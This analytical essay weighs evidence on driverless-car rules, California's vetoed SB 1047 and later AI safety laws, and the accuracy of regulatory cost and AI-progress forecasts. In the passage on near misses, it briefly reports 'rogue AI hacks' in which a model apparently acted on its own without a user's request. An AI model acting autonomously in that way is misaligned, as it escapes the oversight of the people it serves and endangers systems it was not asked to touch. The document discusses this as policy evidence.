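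Human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its crashes were fatal, but only about three caused serious injury or death. If one was fatal, the statistical upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate; if two were, the limit is 2.3, slightly above it. The evidence on deaths is encouraging, but a single crash could determine whether it passes the usual statistical test. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for that test.

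### What a ban does to injuries

A crash rate measures the cars, not the rule. To estimate what a ban does, someone has to guess how people would travel without driverless taxis. For each million driverless miles prevented,

extra injury crashes = (millions of human-driven miles instead × human crash rate) − 0.67.

Here are some possibilities, assuming that people who don't go by car come to no harm:

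| Human driving that replaces a million driverless miles | Human crash rate per million miles | Effect of the ban on injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3.77 (Waymo's benchmark) | 3.10 more |
| 500,000 miles | 3.77 | 1.22 more |
| 1 million miles | 1.49 (IIHS) | 0.82 more |
| 500,000 miles | 1.49 | 0.08 more |
| None | Either | 0.67 fewer |

A ban could easily add less than one mile of human driving for each driverless mile it removes. Without robotaxis, some riders would take a train or stay at home, and robotaxis drive many miles empty. Riders might also choose a professional driver who crashes less than average, but Waymo says no public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A ban increases injuries if human driving replaces at least 18% of the driverless miles under Waymo's benchmark, or at least 45% under the IIHS rate.

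Whether Waymo's service causes a net increase in crashes depends on how much human driving it replaces as well as how much traffic it adds. If driverless trips replaced no human driving, even the first mile would add some risk. If they replaced all of it, traffic would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it argues that its service could cause a net increase only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%.

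We also don't know the human crash rate that would apply in New York. Waymo's own rate is similar everywhere, but its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If every driverless mile had replaced a human-driven one, each million driverless miles that New York prevented would mean 1.4 extra injury crashes if its streets were like Phoenix's and 6.0 if they were like San Francisco's. New York also gets snow, and none of the cities in Waymo's data get much.

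The harm from a delay is the same calculation multiplied by the miles lost. If a city would have had 20 million driverless miles a year, a two-year delay means about 124 more injury crashes using the first row of the table and only three using the fourth. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study that found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But early introduction can also backfire. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Cruise's and one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

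All of these estimates use the record of a company that passed California's permit process, so they don't show that permits are unnecessary. A city that admitted every applicant might have got more companies like Cruise. Cruise's driverless cars had 38 reportable crashes in 2023, compared with Waymo's 16. But Cruise released too little mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate, so its suspension is much harder to judge by results than a ban on Waymo would be. If Cruise did mislead the DMV, that was a reason to suspend it whatever its crash rate.

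### Was the freeway order right?

Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether California should have barred the company from freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and stopped them for part of the following summer.

Even a good average crash rate on freeways wouldn't be enough to judge the DMV's decision, because the DMV was reacting to a particular fault. A car can drive well for thousands of miles and still be dangerous when it enters a closed lane where people are working. Cars running the same software can also make the same mistake, as three of them may have done on 5 November. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in earlier incidents the software had failed to recognise construction zones or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.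 In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman (2025) argues that such "risk hot-spots" matter as well as overall crash rates.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, takes nearly the opposite view. In July, before the order, he said that regulators should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, but it is less useful for dealing with a fault that has recurred after an attempted repair.

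The absence of injuries is weak evidence too. For work zones, exposure is the number of times a car enters one, not the miles it drives. If nobody is hurt in three independent entries, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an injury per entry is still 63%. (This uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), because the shortcut of three divided by exposure fails for such small numbers.) Ten entries without an injury would lower the limit only to 26%.

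Suppose freeway service prevents one injury crash per million miles and the cars enter closed work zones twice in that distance. If all injury crashes count equally, the ban does more good than harm only if more than half of those entries would injure someone. But a car that hits a road crew at speed could kill several people. Someone who considers such a crash ten times as bad as an ordinary injury crash would support the ban if more than 5% of entries would cause one. The three harmless entries are consistent with either side being right.

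Researchers will also struggle to measure the order's effect afterwards. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, so those cities can no longer serve as a comparison group. Some Californian riders will now take a slower Waymo on city streets, while others will take a human-driven car on the freeway. The effect on injuries depends on how many do each.

The order looks reasonable given what the DMV knew at the time. The May corrections hadn't worked, the potential victims were road workers who had never agreed to the risk, and Waymo could keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It would be easier to judge whether to lift the order if Waymo published its freeway miles and every entry into a closed lane, including the harmless ones. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks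 and Transit* describes broader reporting requirements, which may let the state get those figures.

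## California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047

Driverless cars crash often enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers, but the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent are too rare, if they happen at all, for a similar comparison. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No AI disaster of the kind it described has become publicly known since, but because such disasters are so rare, this is only weak evidence that Newsom was right.

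### What the bill would have required

The bill covered only very large AI models. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost over $100 million, according to AGORA's online copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that spent more than $10 million on computing to adapt somebody else's covered model could also be responsible for the result.

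Before training such a model, a company would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for danger. It couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

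Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. From 2026 they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

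### Supporters, opponents and the veto

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited AI researchers. Elon Musk also supported the bill, according to Courthouse News, as did more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, whose statement appears in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

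Most other large AI companies opposed it. OpenAI (2024) wanted federal rules instead and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. ThePrint reported objections from Google and Meta. NVCA (2024), the trade association for venture capital, expected developers to relocate. The most extreme predictions came from Midha (2024), a partner at the investment firm a16z, who said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most startups would have to move and that American open-source AI research would be "completely crushed".

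Much of the argument was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the fullest case that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already answered this objection in June, saying that companies would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. This limit is explicit in the final text, so the kill switch is a poor objection to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

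Representative Zoe Lofgren of California raised a better objection in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She predicted that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. The final bill did require companies to take reasonable care over modified copies, which is hard after strangers have downloaded a model.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He also said that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could create a false sense of security. He wanted rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, and named three experts, including Li, to help develop an alternative (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new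 initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that these were the real reasons, because Newsom had warned weeks earlier that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on the industry. The worry about smaller models is an odd reason for a veto, since it is an argument for covering more models. Newsom's demand for better evidence was more reasonable because, as Lofgren pointed out, nobody had standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm. But partly for that reason, the bill let companies choose their own tests, and Anthropic thought this flexibility made the bill workable.

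### Scoring the predictions

Predictions written down in 2024 are useful because hindsight can't alter them. The table scores some of the clearer ones as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most startups would have to leave California | Midha, June 2024 | Untestable, because the bill never applied |
| Companies would stop releasing open models | Lofgren, August 2024 | Untestable, for the same reason |
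| Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave | OpenAI, August 2024 | Untestable, for the same reason |
| Cheaper computing would bring many smaller developers under the bill | Midha, June 2024 | False on the bill's text |
| Large companies would not withdraw from California | Bengio and colleagues, August 2024 | Untestable for SB 1047; true so far under the later law |
| Rejecting the bill would look more clearly mistaken within a year | Bengio and colleagues, August 2024 | Too vague to score |
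| AI could allow serious misuse in as little as one to three years | Anthropic, August 2024 | Not yet due; the three years end in August 2027 |
| Congress would not act in time | Anthropic, August 2024 | True so far |
| Newsom would work with the legislature on another law | Governor of California, September 2024 | True |

Opponents mostly predicted what would happen if the bill became law. It didn't, so the open models released after the veto can't show whether those predictions were right. Supporters made predictions that could have come true without the bill, but they hedged them. The employees wrote that the most powerful models "may soon" pose severe risks, and *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* describes "a chance" of increasingly dangerous systems in the next few years, so neither statement can turn out false.

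After the veto, Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice warned that without such safeguards AI "may soon" shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* includes the full statement. Neither is publicly known to have happened in the two years since, which is arguably long enough to count as "soon." But here too, because the prediction was only that AI "may" do these things, it hasn't been proven wrong.

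Midha feared that as computing got cheaper, more small developers would cross SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. We can reject this prediction without waiting for events, because the computing also had to cost more than $100 million for the bill to cover a model. If the price of 10²⁶ operations fell to $20 million, the bill would no longer cover a model trained with that amount.

The relocation prediction isn't strictly testable, but it was implausible for most startups. By NVCA's figures, about 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That is an average of $38 million each, pulled up by a few giants, and well under half of what a company would have had to spend on computing for one covered model. A startup might still have worried about losing access to other companies' open models, but moving to Texas wouldn't have restored it. The bill would also have applied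 to any large developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

OpenAI and NVCA also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as a sign that the federal government was dealing with the problem. President Trump revoked the order four months after the veto. In July 2026, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* described the United States as still lacking a federal approach, although two members of Congress had circulated a draft bill.

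### The duties that came back

California passed a replacement, SB 53, in September 2025. The new bill drew on recommendations from the group Newsom had convened, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. New York followed with the RAISE Act. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the third such state law and the first to require independent audits.

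SB 1047's requirements for safety protocols and incident reports returned in three later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists both, along with transparency, as the laws' main subjects. SB 53 generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047. Illinois's law gives them 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)). Only Illinois brought back yearly audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as their starting date, two years later than under SB 1047.

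SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the identity checks for cloud customers. It caps fines at $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. SB 53 kept whistleblower protection, but late amendments narrowed who qualified, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

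These laws make it much harder to evaluate the veto. Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the veto left California without such a law for only one year. From 2026 onwards, the comparison is between a strict law and a milder one. Even in 2025, the difference would have been smaller than these dates suggest, because SB 1047's fines for causing harm would have started only in January 2026.

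Other states don't make a clean comparison group either. According to the GW commentary, many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as some companies did with the GDPR. If they do, people in Texas get much the same protection as people in California.

### Did companies leave after SB 53?

The predicted exodus of leading AI companies hasn't happened. OpenAI and Anthropic, both covered by SB 53, still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that large companies wouldn't leave the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety testing.

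The presence of two headquarters is weaker evidence about SB 1047, because a company might accept a law with $1 million fines and still leave over one with $30 million fines and court-awarded damages. It also doesn't show whether engineers moved away or founders started companies elsewhere. To find out, a researcher could count new AI startups in California and other states, with NVCA's 2024 figures as a starting point. Counting startups would be better than adding up the money they raise, because one huge investment in OpenAI could hide the loss of hundreds of small companies.

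Share prices could in principle show what investors expected the bill to cost. An event study compares a company's return on the day of some news with the return one would expect given how the rest of the market moved that day. Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday, so the study would use returns from Monday, 30 September 2024.

The result probably wouldn't show much. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded. Alphabet, which owns Google, was worth about $2 trillion, so a $10 million fine would have been 0.0005% of its value. Investors may also have expected the veto, and in that case

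price change = loss avoided × (1 − expected chance of a veto).

Suppose the bill would have cost a company 1% of its value and investors thought a veto was 75% likely. The shares would rise by only 0.25% when the veto was announced, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Even a clear rise would reflect expected profits, not any harm to the public.

### What two quiet years are worth

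The absence of an AI catastrophe since the veto is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the yearly risk is either 2% or 0.1%, and that someone in 2024 considers the two equally likely. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is 0.98² = 96.0% if the risk is high and 0.999² = 99.8% if it is low. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.04, so the odds move from 50:50 to about 51:49 in favour of the lower risk.

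Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.98, or about 1.019. To reach odds of 20 to 1,

1.0194ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln 1.0194 ≈ 156 years.

Someone who says in 2026 that events have vindicated Newsom is therefore relying almost entirely on what they already believed in 2024.

This calculation favors the veto's defenders because it assumes the risk stays constant. Supporters of the bill were mainly worried about future models. If they think the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, they expect it to reach 1.6% in the fifth year, but the first two years would look almost the same as under a constant 0.1%. Two quiet years would then leave the odds almost exactly at 50:50.

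A low risk also wouldn't prove that the veto was right, because the size of the possible harm matters. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% and the bill would have halved it. If the catastrophe would do $500 million of damage, the smallest amount in the bill, the protection is worth about $250,000 a year, and the bill was almost certainly a waste of money. For a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the protection is worth $500 million a year.

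A catastrophe would be far more informative about the risk than a quiet year. It is 20 times as likely at an annual risk of 2% as at 0.1%, so one catastrophe would shift the odds as much as 156 quiet years would, in the opposite direction. People would then be tempted to make the reverse mistake of saying that the veto had caused it.

But one disaster wouldn't prove that the bill would have prevented it. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% without the bill and 1% with it. If a disaster occurs without the bill, there is a 50% chance that the bill would have stopped it. If the bill would have reduced the risk only to 1.8%, the chance is 10%. The details of the disaster could change these estimates a great deal. A disaster caused by a model that cost $30 million to train would suggest that Newsom was right about smaller models, since SB 1047 wouldn't have covered that model. If a company had found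 the danger in its own tests of a covered model and released it anyway, the bill would look much more useful.

### Near misses

Smaller incidents happen more often than catastrophes, so they could settle the argument sooner. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September 2026 that SB 53 hadn't covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called that a mistake. SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might therefore have required a report within 72 hours, though reporting the hack afterward wouldn't have prevented it.

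Newsom responded to the alarm over such incidents by ordering state agencies to write new safety rules. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The state announced its next steps in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The order weakens the argument that the veto proves California didn't need such rules. The veto may still have been reasonable in 2024, because Newsom had new evidence by 2026.

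Under the right assumptions, the number of near misses can be very strong evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one serious incident in 100 becomes a catastrophe. A 2% yearly risk of catastrophe then implies about two serious incidents a year, and a 0.1% risk implies one every ten years. Two years without a serious incident would favour the lower risk by about 45 to 1, whereas two years without a catastrophe would barely change the odds. Three serious incidents in two years would favour the higher risk by about 180 to 1.

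The weak point is the figure of one in 100, because nobody knows the true figure for AI. Two people might agree that there will be two serious incidents a year and disagree only about how often one gets out of control. Counting incidents wouldn't settle their disagreement, so they would have to study what stopped each one. It is mildly reassuring if a safeguard worked as designed, but not if only luck prevented something worse, for example because the AI system happened to attack a computer with nothing important on it.

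### Reports, audits and company practice

The new laws require companies to report incidents, which should at least produce a dated list of cases that is more complete than one based on news stories. But as with data breaches under the GDPR, a reporting duty can raise the count even while safety improves. The states also set different deadlines, and as the OpenAI case shows, an alarming event can fall outside the definition of an incident. Weak whistleblower protection makes it easier for a company to leave something out. California can still fix some of these problems as it puts SB 53 into practice, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance around the world.

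A count of incident reports would be more useful if researchers applied one definition to every case, including those from before 2026, and recorded who discovered each incident. If outsiders keep finding incidents that companies didn't report, a low official count doesn't show that incidents are rare.

Audits address that problem more directly, because an outsider checks what the company did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its protocol could give it a good report even if the protocol is very weak. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. Anthropic warned in 2024 that badly designed audits might miss the core safety questions.

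The veto also deprived the public of some of this evidence. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, with redacted reports made public. By now the first audits might have shown whether companies were following their safety protocols, which would help both Newsom's critics and his defenders. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away.

Changes in company practice are the quickest evidence to collect. In August 2024, Anthropic wrote that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks similar to the bill's protocols, while some other companies had none. If those other companies published frameworks only around the time SB 53 took effect, and the first three changed little, the law probably had an effect. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models began five months before SB 53, so a new framework could be a response to those duties instead. A published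 framework may also describe tests that the company runs carelessly or skips when a competitor is about to release a model. To find out, a researcher would need each test's date and result and the model's release date, and would have to check whether the company ever delayed a release because of a test result.

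## Forecasts of what regulation would cost, compared with what it did cost

Most predictions about SB 1047 were too vague to check or depended on the bill taking effect, which it never did. Government agencies make more useful forecasts. Since 1981, presidents have required American federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them, and the European Commission publishes an impact assessment with each big proposal. These forecasts are recorded before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers can compare them with what happened once a rule applies.

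### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score forecasts that come as probabilities is the Brier score. It takes the gap between each probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)².

Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an invented example, with two people forecasting the first year of a law on hiring software:

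| Question | Ada | Ben | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will compliance cost over €50,000 per system on average? | 90% | 40% | Yes |
| Will any of the five largest vendors leave the market? | 70% | 10% | No |
| Will complaints of unfair rejection fall by at least 10%? | 20% | 60% | No |

Ada scores (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18, and Ben scores (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.24. Ada did better, but three questions are far too few to show that she understands regulation better. If complaints had fallen, she would have scored 0.38 and Ben 0.18.

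Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Squaring also heavily penalizes forecasts that are confident and wrong, such as telling a legislature that companies will definitely leave when they end up staying.

A good score doesn't show that a forecaster was right about what the rule caused. Complaints might fall because employers are hiring more people, for example. A better question is whether complaints will fall by 10 percentage points more than in similar places without the law. Nobody can score a forecast about the option a government rejected, except in a simulation that runs both options.

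### Cheaper than forecast, partly because they did less

Agencies usually publish a single figure or a range for a rule's cost, rarely with probabilities, and researchers later check whether the actual cost came close. In the best-known comparison, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) examined 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American. They found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

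People often cite this result as evidence that regulation costs less than people feared, but for rules from the two main federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of cost per unit were often accurate. The inaccurate ones were too low about as often as too high. Most of the difference between forecast and actual costs comes from the quantity of pollution or danger that the rules removed.

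In an example adapted from the study's working paper, an agency expects 100 plants to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant, but only 60 comply.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that comply | 100 | 60 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $12 million |
| Daily emissions cut | 7,500 units | 4,500 units |
| Cost per unit cut | $2,667 | $2,667 |

The agency got the cost per unit exactly right but overestimated both the total cost and the benefit by two thirds. Similarly, companies spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 coke oven rule, mainly because many didn't fully comply. In other cases the problem was smaller than the agency thought. OSHA's cotton dust rule, for example, affected many fewer workers than its analysts had assumed.

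The working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) has the same title but different counts. It covers 25 rules, with 12 overestimates of total cost. The number of underestimates is six in the abstract but two in the results table and text. The abstract is probably wrong, because six is the table's figure for underestimates of cost per unit. The counts published in 2000 are better to quote.

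Some rules were cheaper to follow than agencies expected, often because companies found a better method. In one case, officials set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle after hearing that a stricter limit would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals. When the government later adopted the stricter limit, farmers changed their practices, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

Rulemaking procedure also pushes cost estimates upwards. Agencies often soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost, and they get much of their data from industry, which has little reason to point out that a figure is too high.

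Delay complicates the comparison further. If companies warn that a rule will ruin them and the government postpones it, they have time to find cheaper ways to comply. Harrington and colleagues point out that the original warning may have been about right for a rule that applied immediately, though critics then call it exaggerated. The EU has now postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by more than a year, so low compliance costs in 2028 wouldn't prove that companies were wrong about the cost of complying in 2026.

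### Later reviews are less one-sided

Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) summarised nine new case studies containing 34 comparisons between forecasts and results. Of the 12 cost forecasts, 10 were too high, two were too low and none was within about 25% of the later figure. Of the 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, 10 were too high, six were too low and six were accurate. Morgenstern describes this as a slight tendency to overestimate both.

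The tendency to overestimate costs is slight, even though 10 of the 12 estimates were too high. Five of those 10 come from one study of household appliances, and four come from one study of a water-treatment loan programme in four states. Counting each programme once gives three overestimates and two underestimates.

One of the two underestimates was for the EPA's renewable fuel rule, which required companies to use plant-based fuels or buy credits from others that had. In 2013 the price of those credits implied costs up to 1,400% above the agency's estimate. Speculation explains part of the gap, but the agency had also expected new kinds of biofuel to arrive sooner than they did. Regulators can therefore also be too optimistic about technology.

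In the most careful review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Two of the three researchers work at the EPA, whose estimates they were checking. They gave no general verdict, and could say how total costs compared with the forecast for only three rules. Two had cost less than expected, and one had cost about as much as expected in its first few years.

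For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the EPA hadn't predicted. Car makers, for example, mostly switched to cleaner paint instead of installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes. The most common source of error in the forecasts was the baseline, the agency's estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which was wrong for eight rules. The agency also misjudged technological innovation for six.

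### Are pollution rules a fair guide to AI?

Researchers study the rules they can get data on, and these aren't typical. Eleven of the 28 studies in the 2021 review concern one programme for trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, because American power plants have to report their operations in detail. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 working paper used permits or charges, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. AI laws mostly impose direct duties, so their costs will probably turn out lower than forecast less often than the costs of the rules in these studies did.

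Experts' recollections of what rules cost can't replace data. Several specialists told Harrington and colleagues that detailed evidence showed a particular rule had cost far more or less than predicted, but the researchers looked for that evidence and couldn't find it. Morgenstern recommends choosing future cases at random from all major rules, which would fix the selection problem if the data existed.

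A bigger difference is that the studies mainly count direct costs, such as equipment and its upkeep. They leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation, which are the main effects critics attribute to AI rules. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes the same gap in forecasts about AI, most of which cover only compliance costs. Even if the AI Act's paperwork cost what the Commission forecast, that would not show whether the Act drove away investors.

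The distinction between unit cost and quantity does carry over, though. For an AI law,

total compliance cost = number of systems covered × cost per system,

and the argument over the AI Act has been mostly about the number.

### How many AI systems are high-risk?

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk and so face the main requirements. It put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted more than €10 billion a year by 2025, at least 20 times the Commission's estimate. According to Tech Monitor, the Center also predicted that the rules would reduce AI investment in Europe by 20%.

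CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that its critics seemed to have applied the costs to all AI systems instead of the 10% that the study assumed. If so, correcting the share alone would cut €10 billion to about €1 billion. The two sides also disagreed about quality-management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to show that it follows the rules. Ben Mueller, who wrote the higher forecast, included these systems, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff said most AI companies already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). This dispute is about the baseline, because the law doesn't add that cost for a company that would have had the system anyway.

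A later survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups put the high-risk share at 33% or more, compared with the official estimate of 10%. That difference alone would more than triple the total cost. Whittaker reports in *EU AI Act* that about half of the start-ups expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000, in line with the EU's own estimate of the unit cost, and 19% expected to pay more.

The two percentages don't necessarily conflict. The Commission's figure covered all AI systems, including spam filters and warehouse software, while the survey covered only start-ups that chose to answer. Start-ups may be more likely to work in fields such as health care and hiring, where the Act is strictest. The start-ups that answered also had an interest in a high figure, since the survey report recommended narrowing the high-risk category. The Commission's figure was also uncertain. Axel Voss (2022), a German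 member of the European Parliament, quoted a statement in the Commission's own support study that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the definition. According to the study, companies would also respond to the rules, which could change the proportion again.

Both figures are also based on drafts of the Act. The final version exempts some systems in the listed fields if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which should lower the share. The forecast of €10 billion a year by 2025 can't be checked against actual costs that year, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

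The Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database. Once those duties begin in December 2027, the database should give a rough count, though it may miss companies that wrongly decide they are exempt. It won't show what percentage of AI systems are high-risk, because nobody counts all the AI systems in Europe. A researcher could estimate that percentage sooner by drawing a random sample of AI systems from companies of all sizes and asking several lawyers to classify each one independently under the final text. Frequent disagreement among the lawyers would also matter, because companies would have to pay for advice just to learn whether the law applied to them.

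The survey's most alarming result will be harder to check. Some 16% of the start-ups said they would consider giving up AI development or leaving the EU. They may do neither, and moving wouldn't by itself free a company from the Act. A useful follow-up would contact the same start-ups in 2028, count how many had moved or closed, and compare them with a similar group whose products the high-risk rules don't cover.

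### AI progress beat most forecasts

Forecasts about AI rules depend on forecasts of AI progress, which have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and not by much.

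Todd, a writer on AI and careers, expected faster AI progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

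The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the result counts as a solution, his Brier score on that question is (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible.

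The number of misses makes this record look worse than it is, because many of the questions depend on how fast AI improves in general, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get most of them wrong in the same direction. Todd attributes his own early errors largely to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last. Other groups did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 points.

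Forecasts of AI's economic effects held up well too. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been much. A government estimating the cost of a rule needs these forecasts more than it needs forecasts of AI's mathematics scores.

### What a wrong baseline does to the sums

Underestimating AI progress can make a rule look either better or worse than it is. Suppose a government considers a safety check that would delay new AI systems by six months. It expects the delay to cost €200 million in lost benefits and prevent €250 million of harm, for a net benefit of €50 million. If AI then improves faster than expected, the actual net benefit could be higher or lower.

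| | Cost of the delay | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | €200 million | €250 million | €50 million |
| AI twice as useful, no more dangerous | €400 million | €250 million | −€150 million |
| AI twice as useful, three times as dangerous | €400 million | €750 million | €350 million |

The same error in forecasting progress could make the rule a mistake or well worth its cost, depending on whether the dangers grow faster than the benefits. People who say that fast progress obviously strengthens or weakens the case for regulation are assuming that one grows faster than the other. An estimate should therefore show results for several rates of progress, as Fraas and colleagues recommend for uncertain quantities such as energy prices.

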